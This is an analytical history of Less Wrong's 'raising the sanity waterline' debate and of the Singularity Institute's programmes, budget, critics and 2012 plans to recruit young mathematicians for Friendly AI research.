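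Muehlhauser classified the essays differently in January 2011, before he ran the institute. In *Back to the Basics of Rationality* he gave Less Wrong at least two goals, raising the sanity waterline and attracting "some of the best human brains on the planet" to Friendly AI. He assigned most of the Sequences, and Yudkowsky's forthcoming books, to the first goal. He argued for spending more effort on the basics, partly on the grounds that a wider readership would mean more donations to the institute. He said he did not work on the second goal himself because he lacked the mathematics.

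Muehlhauser also described how he lost his own Christian faith, which bears on the thought experiment about the course. He lost it because he came across some very basic arguments for non-belief, such as those in Dan Barker's *Losing Faith in Faith*, which addresses religion directly. Technical ideas about evidence played no part. Other readers reported the opposite, including one who said that he started reading the blogs at about 12 and that they were one of the main reasons he stopped being a Christian.

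### Whether there is a single waterline, and how to measure it

The waterline metaphor suggests that some errors take less skill to avoid than others, so people stop making those first as their skill improves. One Less Wrong commenter thought that this was a poor model of how people hold beliefs and a misleading guide to action. JGWeissman replied that the commenter had misunderstood the metaphor, which was meant to connect each skill with the mistakes it prevents. Someone who avoids a mistake only because his friends do has not learned the skill.

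The critic accepted the correction and restated the idea more exactly. If consistently using each skill rules out certain false beliefs, then a person's false beliefs show which skills he does not consistently use. The skills that everyone in a group consistently uses form the group's waterline. This gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of people cannot be ranked. For example, if one person handles probabilities well but gives in to social pressure, and another handles probabilities badly but resists social pressure, neither ranks above the other.

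He still rejected the concept because he did not believe anyone could learn a skill well enough to use it on every subject. He thought that even the most rational people had topics on which their basic skills failed, and that those who believed they were above the waterline would be less likely to notice. The reply was that a skill can be useful without being perfectly reliable, since someone who uses it 90% of the time should make the corresponding mistake at most 10% of the time.

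That limit holds only if people lapse equally often on every subject. A man who reasons carefully about cars, mortgages and medicine but never about religion may use his skills 90% of the time and still get no benefit from them on religion. The broad strategy depends on whether people would use their skills on AI risk, which can't be inferred from an average.

Measuring the waterline was equally difficult. In March 2013, a commenter on a repost of the essay asked whether the waterline had risen at all in four years and how anyone would know. He suggested that, in the short term, one could list specific follies, such as horoscopes and homeopathy, and count how often they appear in the press and how much people spend on them. But the list would need constant revision, because people replace one folly with another and might turn to healing crystals if homeopathy disappeared.

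Somebody answered with a list of improvements that included more open climate science, progress towards decriminalising marijuana, a libertarian trend among the young and some "pushback" against feminism. The list reads like one person's political preferences, and another commenter added developments that he thought were making things worse. Without an agreed measure, it is easy to confuse the claim that society is becoming saner with the claim that it is moving towards the speaker's views.

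In December 2016 a Less Wrong user called moridinamael tried to do better in *Measuring the Sanity Waterline*, by collecting statistics that might move with it. More schooling and more awareness of world events would count as improvements. Religiosity, births to adolescents and spending on unproven medical treatments would count the other way. Commenters found trouble with nearly all of them:

- Trying an unproven treatment can be sensible if it is cheap and safe, and Yudkowsky himself had tried an unusual diet.
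- People who believe that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 often do better than average in quizzes on world events.
- A country that sends 98% of its young people to college may be no saner than one that sends 30% and trains most of the others at work.
- If every Seventh-day Adventist in America became an atheist and joined a violent political group, religiosity would fall, but the waterline might not rise.

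The last example is consistent with Yudkowsky's essay, in which he argued that getting rid of religion would not by itself make people saner. His experiment avoids this difficulty by teaching students only general skills and then comparing them with a control group, a comparison that national statistics don't allow. Another danger was Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being informative once people try to improve it directly. Moridinamael proposed tracking many measures at once, on the theory that twenty are harder to distort than one.

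A more promising suggestion was the Brier score, which grades forecasts given as probabilities. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The score measures something close to what the essays were meant to teach. To find the waterline, though, someone would have to test a representative sample of the public every year, and moridinamael did not think anyone was collecting such data widely.

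One commenter in the same discussion wrote that building a Friendly AI takes "a relatively small team of top-notch rationalists", while raising the waterline takes very basic lessons that can reach millions or billions of people. He had asked adults in the street to solve x² + 4x + 3 = 0 and found hardly anyone who could. A commenter on *Making Rationality General-Interest* (2013) proposed a compromise of starting with the smartest people, who are the easiest and most valuable to teach, and working down. In the short term, this would be hard to distinguish from the targeted strategy.

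### Alexander's doubt about advanced rationality

Scott Alexander, one of Less Wrong's first regular contributors, raised a different objection within a month of the waterline essay. His "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great", dated 9 April 2009, concerned people who already reasoned fairly well. By "extreme" rationality he meant the techniques of Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, beyond what an intelligent person with some knowledge of science already has. He could find almost no evidence that these techniques made people more successful.

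When another user had asked readers to list the benefits they had gained, only a handful replied, and most of what they listed was not very practical. Salamon was one of the few with an impressive list. Alexander expected even these reports to be too favourable, because people who spend a long time learning something want to believe that it helped. He was also discouraged by the example of Alfred Korzybski, who had promoted an earlier system for clearer thinking. Korzybski's followers included no unusual number of geniuses, and the only one Alexander knew of who had used the system to build an empire was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

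Alexander's main explanation was that people usually lack willpower rather than knowledge of the right decision. RickJS had complained in March that his rational side could not get him to work eight-hour days to save humanity. Alexander also thought that people who are wildly irrational about politics or religion become hard-headed when their own money is involved. He added that much skill is not explicit, since a pool player does not improve by studying the equations that govern the balls. He guessed that the correlation between advanced rationality and success was about 0.1, which would mean that rationality explains roughly 1% of the variation in success.

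Alexander tested himself by tracking his conscious decisions for a few days and noting any that he thought had at least a one-in-three chance of having been changed by the advanced techniques. He found practically none. He invited others to try the same, and conceded that the experiment was badly controlled.

One commenter replied with a list of ordinary mistakes that training ought to prevent, such as asking people to join a basketball game because you are short of players instead of telling them what they would get out of it. Another doubted that this required an art of rationality, since a short list of reminders would work nearly as well in a tiny fraction of the time. A third answered that it was better to learn the pattern behind the mistakes than to memorise them all.

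Another reply dealt with Alexander's evidence from famous successes. If the only way to get rich were to win a lottery with poor odds, sensible people would not buy tickets, so all the rich would be irrational even though sensible people did better on average. Rationality could therefore benefit the ordinary rationalist even if few of the most successful people were rationalists. This argument does not explain why so few of Less Wrong's own readers could name a benefit.

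Alexander's doubt applies more to training Less Wrong's readers than to raising the waterline of a whole society. He thought it uncontroversial that there were "massive benefits" in bringing very irrational people up to the level of the average intelligent person, which is roughly what raising the waterline would mean. He doubted the value of further training for people already above that level, who made up most of Less Wrong's audience.

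Alexander also left truth, philosophy and clarity of mind out of his definition of a benefit, and said that he had gained a great deal of clarity himself. Yudkowsky needed people to see the case for a remote and unfamiliar danger. Judging that case is more like philosophy or politics, where Alexander agreed that people reason badly, than like business. So the techniques could have brought the institute supporters even if they did little for readers' careers. But if a lack of willpower was what usually held people back, many of those who came to believe in the danger would do very little about it.

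## The Singularity Institute's programmes and budget, 2009 to 2011

Less Wrong gave the Singularity Institute a pool of interested readers, and in the summer of 2009 the institute began inviting some of them to California. Over the next two years it ran a residential programme, two training camps and an annual conference, and it paid Yudkowsky while he turned the Sequences into books. A supporter of either aim could have defended almost all of this spending, so it is hard to say how the institute split its resources between the two, even though the budget was small.

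### The Visiting Fellows

Salamon advertised for summer interns at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (2009). Applicants only had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her list of other useful qualities began with "dazzling brilliance" at mathematics or philosophy, but also included being able to write, organise events or get dull work done reliably. Possible projects included forecasting AI, writing academic papers and testing courses in rationality.

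Fifteen people spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara. In December Salamon opened the programme to applicants all year round and called the participants Visiting Fellows. The institute paid for their room and board, and for flights if they needed them, but offered no other stipend.

This search was much wider than Yudkowsky's search for programmers. In the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon asked for managers, web designers, people with legal training, extraverts, and anyone different enough from the typical Less Wrong reader to notice what the others missed. At least 19 people emailed her in response. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that Salamon and others in Vassar's circle were "more effective cooperators than I am", and that he could work with a much more restricted set of people.

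Salamon also had a reason for combining recruitment with training. When an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked what to learn to be useful, she put rationality first, ahead of mathematics and programming. She thought people who reason as badly as most of the population can do harm by acting on conclusions about the distant future. On this view, persuading people to care about AI risk without teaching them to weigh evidence may make things worse.

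The Fellows did many kinds of work. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of holiday at the house in 2009 and helped with the Summit's website, several papers and The Uncertain Future, a site that turns a visitor's probability estimates into a forecast about AI. The developer later returned to look for a programming job in the Bay Area, partly to earn money to donate. The funnel formula counts only researchers, so it leaves out people like this, but the institute needed donors too. Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, told Karnofsky in February 2011 that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

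By then the Fellows were doing more theoretical work. They were trying to model Friendliness and revise a theory of how an AI should make decisions. They were also thinking about why humanity has seen no sign of aliens, and what this implies about its chances of colonising the stars.

The quality of their research is harder to judge. Most of the papers from 2009 were for conferences on computing and philosophy, and staff members wrote or co-wrote several of them. In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011), Kaj Sotala counted 15 papers on the institute's publications page for those three years. Other authors had cited only one of them, and only once. New papers take time to collect citations, but this is still a poor result for work the institute hoped would start academic literatures on AI risk. Sotala thought the Sequences, at about a million words, might well have more impact than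 all the articles from the institute and the Future of Humanity Institute together, though he admitted this was very hard to quantify.

Muehlhauser was probably the recruit who changed the institute most. He arrived as an intern in April 2011, became a Visiting Fellow, and was running the organisation before the end of the year. He had said in January that he lacked the mathematics for Friendly AI research, so the institute would have missed him if it had recruited only for mathematical talent.

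### The Minicamp and the Boot Camp

The Fellows programme in its existing form ended in March 2011. The institute replaced it with a Rationality Boot Camp, which Murray expected to run from the first week of June to mid-August. It also held a Rationality Minicamp that lasted about a week. Salamon and Muehlhauser organised the Minicamp and admitted 25 people. They taught participants to make rough numerical estimates and to change their habits and emotions, and Muehlhauser gave advice on body language and clothes. The group also spent an evening thinking of ways to reduce the risk from unfriendly AI and estimating how much good each one would do per dollar.

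On the last day, participants filled in an anonymous survey with answers on a scale from zero to ten. Salamon published the results and repeated most of them the next spring in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), which advertised three more camps.

| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 9.3 | 10 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 8.8 | 9 |
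| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality? | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 6.9 | 7 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Epistemic rationality, the skill of reaching true beliefs, is the part of the training that matters most if better reasoning is supposed to lead people to take AI risk seriously. Participants rated their improvement in it slightly below their improvement in social skills, and they were much more certain that they had enjoyed themselves than that they had improved.

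A Less Wrong reader warned that people who have just spent a week in impressive company may mistake that for having become impressive themselves. When others questioned her use of the word "success", Salamon explained that she meant it in the sense that a good party or conference is a success, and that it would be strange to conclude from such data that the camp had created new "uber-rationalists".

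Salamon had planned a better test. Participants and a comparison group answered a long survey about their income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, and the institute intended to survey them again a year later. But the comparison group was made up of applicants who had passed the first round of selection and failed the second. If the participants did better over the year, this might only show that Salamon and her colleagues were good at picking promising people. They had discussed admitting people at random but decided to take the 25 they most wanted. They recorded who had narrowly missed a place, so they could check whether those applicants did as well as the participants.

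With so few people, they would have learned little even from a random draw. A study with 25 participants and 25 controls has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect on income or happiness from one week of classes.

Salamon's advertisement came out before the year was up, so she could offer only the exit survey and testimonials. She gave no survey figures for the Boot Camp, although it was about ten times as long. When a reader asked to see negative comments too, she posted the participants' answers to a question about what had not worked.

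A participant who worked at the games company Valve described the Minicamp's effects almost a year later. He dressed better and felt more relaxed with strangers, and five people had told him he must play the guitar. He had also decided to want children because his wife did, and had come to want them by spending time with other people's children. He used what he had learned to make decisions at work, but said many of his actions still did not match his beliefs. Another participant reported earning more and saving over $1,000 by negotiating. If the camp caused these changes, they are substantial and count against Alexander's doubt that such training does much for people who already reason well. But people who volunteer such reports are probably those who gained most, and neither man's improvements had much to do with AI.

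The 2012 prices give some idea of what a camp cost. Salamon charged $650 for a three-day camp and said that a retreat centre cost at least $90 per person per night, for four nights. About five staff members spent over a month preparing each camp, most of them on $3,000 a month. With 24 participants, fees would bring in $15,600, while lodging, meals and staff would cost roughly $23,600, leaving the institute to pay about a third of the cost even at such low salaries.

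### The Singularity Summit

The Summit reached far more people than the Fellows programme or the camps. The institute started it with Peter Thiel, an investor, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author known for his optimistic predictions about AI. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge and look for sponsors. By 2011 the conference was attracting about 1,000 people, and far more watched recordings online.

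The Summit also cost the institute very little on balance. A Less Wrong member with no connection to the institute reviewed its tax filings from 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He had expected to find the Summit losing money, but its income had kept pace with its rising costs, and in 2010 it produced a surplus. He argued that if the conference persuaded anybody to help, the institute got that help for nothing. This leaves out the time staff spent on the event, which they could have spent on research.

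The Summit does not fit the broad strategy, despite its large audience, because people came to hear about future technology and nobody was trying to teach them to reason. In August 2011 the Singularity Institute justified the Summit as a way to spread its message and raise funds, and said it also sometimes brought in "new top-level researchers". It named three speakers who had gone on to do relevant work: the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and the economist James Miller, who had defended the chemist in 2008. But people who agree to speak at such a conference are usually interested in the subject already, so it's unclear how much of the three speakers' work the Summit caused.

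Karnofsky watched two of the institute's famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, speak at Summits and concluded in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that both probably disagreed with it about AI. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions rather than from a theory of Friendliness. Karnofsky suspected they might be supporting the institute because of the Summit or out of a general interest in ambitious technology.

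### Where $500,000 a year went

Murray gave Karnofsky figures for the Fellows and for four salaries. The table shows the Fellows' monthly cost multiplied by 12, and its last line is the remainder of the $500,000 total.

| Activity | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellows, at about $15,000 a month | $180,000 | 36% |
| Yudkowsky, writing books on rationality | $80,000 | 16% |
| Vassar, president | $60,000 | 12% |
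| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 | 10% |
| Salamon, academic outreach | $36,000 | 7% |
| Everything else | $94,000 | 19% |

The Fellows programme was by far the largest item, but 36% is a yearly rate rather than what the institute spent in any particular year. Since the programme stopped at the end of March, it would have cost about $45,000 in 2011, and Murray gave no figure for the Boot Camp that followed. Some of the money also went to Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, who were more like staff and each received $1,500 a month on top of room and board. That adds up to $54,000 a year, or 30% of the Fellows budget if the $15,000 a month included these payments.

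The $500,000 total probably leaves out most of the cost of the Summit. The conference had already cost $101,577 in 2007 and became more expensive every year, so its full cost would be too large to be included in the last line of the table. Murray may have counted only the Summit's net cost, which was close to zero.

The tax filings support the overall scale. Karnofsky took a 2009 budget of $541,080 from them, and Willey told him by email that the institute had received $631,794 that year. The filings list Yudkowsky's 2009 pay as $95,000, which appears to contradict Murray's figure of $80,000. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary early. If the $95,000 covered 13 months, he earned about $88,000 a year, which is reasonably close to Murray's figure. The filings cannot confirm the Fellows' share, because the institute did not itemise its programme spending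 in enough detail. *SIAI—An Examination* ends with suggestions for the institute, including that it provide more detail on this spending.

Two former employees stole $118,803 from the institute in 2009, equal to 22% of that year's budget and enough to run the Fellows programme for almost eight months. By July 2012 the institute had won judgments ordering them to repay all of it, and had recovered several thousand dollars.

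The institute also depended heavily on a few rich supporters, and by early 2011 Less Wrong had not yet changed that. Murray estimated the institute's income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or between 36% and 50%. The person who examined the filings had expected mostly small donations from enthusiasts.

Louie Helm, the institute's director of development, later complained on Less Wrong that Murray had not spoken for the institute. Helm said that Karnofsky had picked an employee who "didn't know anything", and that calling the result an interview with the institute was a lie. He thought nobody in charge had seen the notes before publication, and that board members would have sent many corrections. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, and that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray. He added that Vassar and Willey had both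 sent corrections, which he had made. Helm thanked him and said he had not known any of this.

So the president and the chief operating officer both had a chance to correct the figures. They were still rough estimates, and Karnofsky and the staff had agreed to publish them as such. I trust the estimates to show that the Fellows cost more than Yudkowsky's salary, but not that the Fellows' share was 36% rather than 30%.

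### The same money by purpose

When Karnofsky asked what the institute did, Murray sorted its work into four groups. The staff did theoretical work on Friendly AI, published papers to gain prestige, and spread the word, which he called "evangelism". The fourth was Vassar's aim of organising good thinkers to solve important problems outside AI. Murray said evangelism was meant to get more people interested in the institute and prepare the ground for a Friendly AI team. He did not mention improving the public's reasoning.

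Vassar's plan came closest to that. He hoped to form a Persistent Problems Group, a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on practical but confusing subjects such as diet. This would help ordinary people directly. Vassar also hoped it would show that people can be skilled at making sense of the world, and the staff hoped it would help prove their competence to outsiders like Karnofsky. At the time of the interview, the group still needed funding and might end up outside the institute.

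Yudkowsky's books could serve both aims, and so could the Fellows programme, which produced Less Wrong posts as well as work on Friendliness and gave the staff a few months to get to know possible recruits. Salamon was trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals, which belongs with the targeted strategy. If Vassar's whole salary counts towards the broad strategy, which is generous because he was also running the institute, the $500,000 divides as follows:

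| Purpose | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both aims (Fellows, Yudkowsky) | $260,000 | 52% |
| Broad strategy only (Vassar) | $60,000 | 12% |
| Targeted strategy only (Salamon) | $36,000 | 7% |
| Administration and unidentified | $144,000 | 29% |

Between 12% and 64% of the institute's budget could defensibly be attributed to the broad strategy, and between 7% and 59% to the targeted strategy. The ranges are wide because most of the money in the higher figures could be counted towards either strategy. A donor who cared about only one of the aims therefore could not tell from the accounts how much of a gift would support it.

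The same spending can serve both aims. A book that improves 10,000 people's thinking might also attract one good mathematician. But the aims sometimes call for different choices. A book meant mainly for future researchers should contain more mathematics than one for the public, and a house meant for possible researchers should admit different people from one meant for possible donors. The budget does not show which aim the institute favoured in such cases.

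Less Wrong was cheap to run but took up a great deal of staff time, above all Yudkowsky's, which never appeared in the accounts. He was the institute's best-paid employee and its most experienced researcher on Friendly AI, and in February 2011 he was spending most of his time on two books for a general audience. To anyone who thought that progress depended on a handful of exceptional people, the loss of his research time probably mattered much more than $80,000.

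### What the institute planned in August 2011

The institute's strategic plan comes closer to an official statement of priorities. Its three strategies are to solve research problems, gather people and money, and improve the organisation. The broad aim appears in one item under the second strategy, where the institute called for better critical thinking "in the wider world" and wanted the resulting thinkers "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising".

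The item comes under a heading about developing Less Wrong and the rationality community "as a resource for Singularity Institute". So in its official plan, the institute valued better reasoning mainly because it would help the institute. In 2009, by contrast, Yudkowsky had been happy for most new rationalists to work on other causes. But a strategic plan is written partly for donors, and the staff may have cared about better reasoning for its own sake without saying so there.

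The institute described its targeted strategy in more detail. Besides scouting at mathematical and programming contests, it proposed to visit universities and get to know professors who taught relevant subjects. If fundraising rose by $500,000 a year, which would roughly double its spending, it would hire two more full-time researchers and offer large prizes for solving important problems. It would also run a two-week summer programme for students who had qualified for olympiad training or placed in the top 50 in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. (SPARC later recruited similar students.) The students would try some research, and the institute hoped a few might join its team.

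If fundraising stayed level, the institute would invite four to eight more research associates and Yudkowsky would still finish his books, but the summer programme, its most ambitious plan for finding mathematicians, would have to wait for new money. Yudkowsky was already drawing a salary and had started writing, whereas the programme would have been a new expense, so this does not prove that the institute thought the books more important.

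The institute also gave up on some of the recruiting. Muehlhauser reviewed the plan in July 2012 and judged that, with the funds available, the only worthwhile way to find researchers was to sign up more associates and hire more people. The Singularity Institute (2012) reported several new research associates and about a dozen remote researchers. A year after the plan, the institute had not carried out the visits to olympiads or its main project for the general public, the rationality books. The books were on hold, and it had hired a popular science author to work on them later.

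The institute planned to hand rationality training to what became CFAR. In a Less Wrong discussion, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), one reader asked why it was not handing over the Summit as well, if it wanted to concentrate on Friendly AI. He wrote that an uncharitable observer might suspect that somebody inside the institute opposed the training but not the conference.

Other readers offered better explanations. One pointed out that most people will never have anything to do with AI research, so improving their reasoning is a worthy but separate goal. Donors to the institute expect their money to go to AI. He also worried that many sceptics and atheists regarded the singularity as a fringe belief, so linking the two would hurt the reputation of rationality more than it helped that of AI risk. Another thought that training could grow into a self-supporting programme in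 every major city, and would then take up all the institute's attention.

A staff member replied that the institute might eventually spin off the Summit too, but that spinning off the training was more urgent. Both of the readers' arguments seem sound to me, and they raise a problem for the broad strategy. If improving people's reasoning were an efficient way to reduce AI risk, an institute devoted to AI risk should have been happy for that work to take over. Most supporters of the split seem to have assumed that it was not an efficient way to reduce the risk.

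The separation gave donors a clearer choice. In its summer 2012 fundraiser, the institute promised to spend gifts marked for CFAR only on CFAR, and all other gifts only on its own research and outreach. But it still counted the training as its own outreach. In *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had met its goal for outreach, education and fundraising, "especially, through CFAR".

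### Should a rational group have more to show?

In 2011 Karnofsky told the staff that he saw few achievements of the kind that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The institute's mission did not require any of these, but his opinion of it depended on whether its people had rare insight and rationality, and he thought people with those qualities should be able to use them to achieve something impressive. Trying would also let them check their work against something other than their own intuitions.

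The staff gave two reasons for the short list. The first was that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but decided it solved the wrong problem. The second was that they feared publishing general knowledge about how to build AI would help others build a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggested they work on something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed, but said they were still discussing it.

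I think Karnofsky was right to ask for a test but that his examples were too demanding. A group with $500,000 a year would have struggled to compete with Google at translation however rational it was, so failing would have been weak evidence that it was irrational. An easier test would have been to publish forecasts on ordinary questions and let outsiders score them.

By May 2012 Karnofsky had become more critical. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he wrote that he had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but that they did not show their author was rational, any more than good essays about basketball would show skill at basketball. He worried that an unjustified belief in its own rationality might lead the institute's staff to dismiss critics as irrational and hire only people who shared their assumptions. Rationality training could win the institute more support only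 if rational people would reach the same views, and he saw no sign that anybody was checking whether they would.

This objection applies to both aims. If the staff were no more rational than other clever people, they were not specially qualified to teach the public, and their judgement of who was good enough to join a research team deserved less trust.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly, at least at the levels anyone knows how to teach. He suggested that inheriting a billion dollars or being born with an excellent work ethic would do more to make someone successful. He thought the staff were more rational than most people, but that they, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were. He added that the institute's leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation.

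Karnofsky responded that among people with a good education and enough money to live on, rationality was a strong predictor. Muehlhauser pointed out that the studies he relied on were of privileged Westerners. A commenter suggested that the two men meant different things by rationality. He thought that psychologists mostly measure whether people avoid well-known biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and that few people's biggest problems are of that kind. He also thought that Karnofsky was unusually good at avoiding more practical mistakes, and that this was partly why GiveWell had been more successful.

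The more strongly rationality leads to success, the more the missing achievements matter. An outsider might start with even odds that the staff are exceptionally rational, and assume that 10% of ordinary groups like theirs would have done something impressive by 2012.

- If 80% of exceptionally rational groups would have done so, as somebody who agrees with Karnofsky might think, the lack of achievements lowers the probability from 50% to about 18%.
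- If only 20% of them would have done so, as somebody who agrees with Muehlhauser might think, it falls only to about 47%.

Muehlhauser's answer is therefore a reasonable defence of the staff, but it weakens the case for the training they were selling. If rationality hardly affects how well people do, most participants should not expect a camp to change their lives much. The institute could reply that the training was meant to help people see the truth about AI rather than get ahead, and Alexander would have allowed this. But the advertisement for the 2012 camps opens with a former participant recommending them to anyone "looking for superpowers".

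Muehlhauser's explanation of the gap between the institute's goals and its activities was more convincing. He agreed that it had done mostly "movement-building" and little direct research. He wrote that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and a pool of smart people who cared about AI risk large enough to include a few "superhero mathematicians". He said the institute had neither until very recently, and needed Less Wrong, the Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction to get them. The institute's budget of $500,000 a year was certainly far below what he said such a team would need.

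On this account, all the movement-building was part of the targeted strategy. In January 2011, before he had to defend the institute, Muehlhauser had described most of the Sequences as an effort to raise the sanity waterline. Both descriptions may be sincere, since the essays could serve both purposes. But in 2012 he had a good reason to emphasise recruitment, because he was answering a critic who had asked what the institute's activities had to do with AI, and the institute's supporters were anxious to see more research.

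If the purpose was recruitment, the results by late 2011 were disappointing. A Less Wrong reader observed that several years of Yudkowsky's writing did not seem to have brought the institute a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. Somebody familiar with the institute's plans replied that a growing number of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, and that some had started doctorates in AI. But the institute did not have much of a team or research programme for them to join, and would not until Yudkowsky finished his book and returned to research. The shortage of researchers was therefore partly a result of the institute having its only researcher write a book instead of doing research.

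## The 2012 plan to reach mathematically gifted students

By the summer of 2012, the Singularity Institute was handing rationality training over to CFAR, and Muehlhauser could say more plainly whom the institute itself was looking for. That June he published two Less Wrong posts on the subject, part of a series on how donors could "purchase" reductions in AI risk. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012) lists ways to find gifted students and interest them in the problem, and *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) describes the researchers he hoped some of them would become.

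### Why students, and how to reach them

Muehlhauser thought much of the work on Friendly AI would require new mathematics, so the institute should recruit from mathematics and computer science. He preferred young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, had not yet settled into careers and "status games", and were better at inventing new mathematics, since mental ability declines with age.

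Readers argued mostly about the third reason. One asked whether the institute would turn away Edward Witten, a celebrated physicist then aged 60, if he offered to help, and pointed out that Yudkowsky was already 32. The institute replied that it was targeting young people without excluding older ones. Another reader cited a 1988 review by Simonton, which found that mathematicians produce most in their late twenties or early thirties and later fall to less than a quarter of that rate. He then remembered his own earlier post, based mostly on newer data, which found that middle-aged scientists were the most productive. Even in Simonton's review, the average quality of a contribution did not fall with age, so an older recruit might publish less without publishing worse work.

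The other two reasons are stronger, but they concern who is likely to agree rather than who would do the best work. A 17-year-old risks little by taking up an odd subject, while a professor who does so may lose grants and the respect of colleagues. The drawback is the wait before students can contribute. A commenter signing as reup estimated that students of this age would need at least another five to ten years to learn enough for basic research, or until 2017 to 2022 at the earliest for the students of 2012. Someone replied that the institute could use those years to interest the students in rationality and existential risk.

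Muehlhauser listed three projects already in the works and three that would need more money:

| Project | Status | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC, the summer programme | In the works | About $30,000 |
| Printing the first chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) in Taiwan for leading departments | In the works | Estimate in progress |
| Sending *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays, to bright students | In the works | Estimate in progress |
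| Sponsoring and attending the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and TopCoder's high school contest | Needs funding | Estimate in progress |
| A network of mathematically able people to talk to promising students | Needs funding | Estimate in progress |
| Writing a list of open problems in Friendly AI | Needs funding | None given |

SPARC was the only project listed with a price, and the same money would have paid for two months of the Visiting Fellows programme. In 2011, the institute had already proposed going to olympiads. The network was more elaborate: the institute would schedule conversations with important prospects and make sure each interested student had a "next person" to talk to.

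The plan to post books to students divided readers. JoshuaZ thought it might look like spam and make the institute seem like a group of cranks. Another reader replied that a free book would not have put him off at the students' age, and that a collection from Oxford University Press would look respectable.

The list of open problems came at the end but was more important than that placement suggests. Muehlhauser hoped it would attract people who liked interesting problems but did not care about AI risk. It would also have shown outsiders how hard the work was. One reader found the institute's suggested reading less intimidating than he had expected and asked why typical graduate students would not be good enough. He was told that this was the time to give him the list, but the institute did not have one. He also asked whether raw mathematical talent was really the best predictor of success,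 and was told, "No, I'm not sure."

Would-be recruits got a friendlier reception than the chemist had a few years before. A 20-year-old second-year university mathematics student, already persuaded about AI risk, asked how to find out whether he was good enough. The institute gave him an email address and suggested reading. It told a young programmer that it needed plenty of help besides elite talent. Another reader took this as a dismissal and objected that professors do not tell students they are too stupid to contribute. The institute replied that it had meant only that the programmer should get in touch whether or not he was "elite".

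### Harry Potter as a recruiting tool

Muehlhauser thought HPMOR was one of the best tools the institute had for reaching young mathematicians. The institute was looking for only a handful of people, but each extra reader of this free and popular story cost it almost nothing, so it did not matter financially if nearly all of them were unsuitable. The story is also very long, and its hero keeps stopping to explain experiments and probability, so readers who dislike such explanations are likely to give up.

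Suppose that one in 10,000 of the people who start the story has the mathematical ability the institute wanted, and that such people are 20 times as likely as others to finish it. Then about one in 500 of those who finish has that ability. That proportion is poor for an expensive programme but good for a free story that also points its readers to Less Wrong. Under the broad strategy, the other 499 also count if they reason better afterwards.

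The evidence that HPMOR selected for talent in this way is weak. Muehlhauser wrote that "a surprisingly large proportion" of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, but he gave no figure or source. A survey comparing those departments with others, such as history and law, could easily have tested the claim. Even a high figure would show only that mathematicians enjoyed the story. To find out whether the story recruited anybody, the institute would have had to ask its researchers how they first heard of the problem and whether they would have come anyway. Muehlhauser also planned to distribute printed chapters, which implies that he thought many people in the leading departments had not read it yet.

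### The six criteria

In the second post Muehlhauser set out what a member of a Friendly AI team would need. He called people who met the description "superhero mathematicians", and said that these were only some of the biggest criteria:

1. High intelligence and mathematical skill, probably at the level of an IMO medallist, because the team would have to invent a great deal of mathematics.
2. Trustworthiness, because most of the work would concern the design of AI itself and could be dangerous in careless hands.
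3. Altruism, because the fate of humanity might depend on them.
4. Hard work and determination.
5. Deep commitment to reducing AI risk, so that a hedge fund or Google could not hire them away with everything they knew.
6. Unusual rationality, to avoid philosophical confusion and help the group work together.

He thought the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0", especially because of the fifth criterion. The institute would therefore have to create them. Since mathematical ability seemed even harder to change than the other qualities, he proposed to select for it first and work on the rest afterwards:

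1. Find people with the required mathematical ability.
2. Train them in AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

The plan first selects people with a mathematical test and then trains those who pass in rationality, so it needs far less training than the broad strategy does. But it still depends on that training working, and a year earlier the institute had been unable to show that its Minicamp made people more rational.

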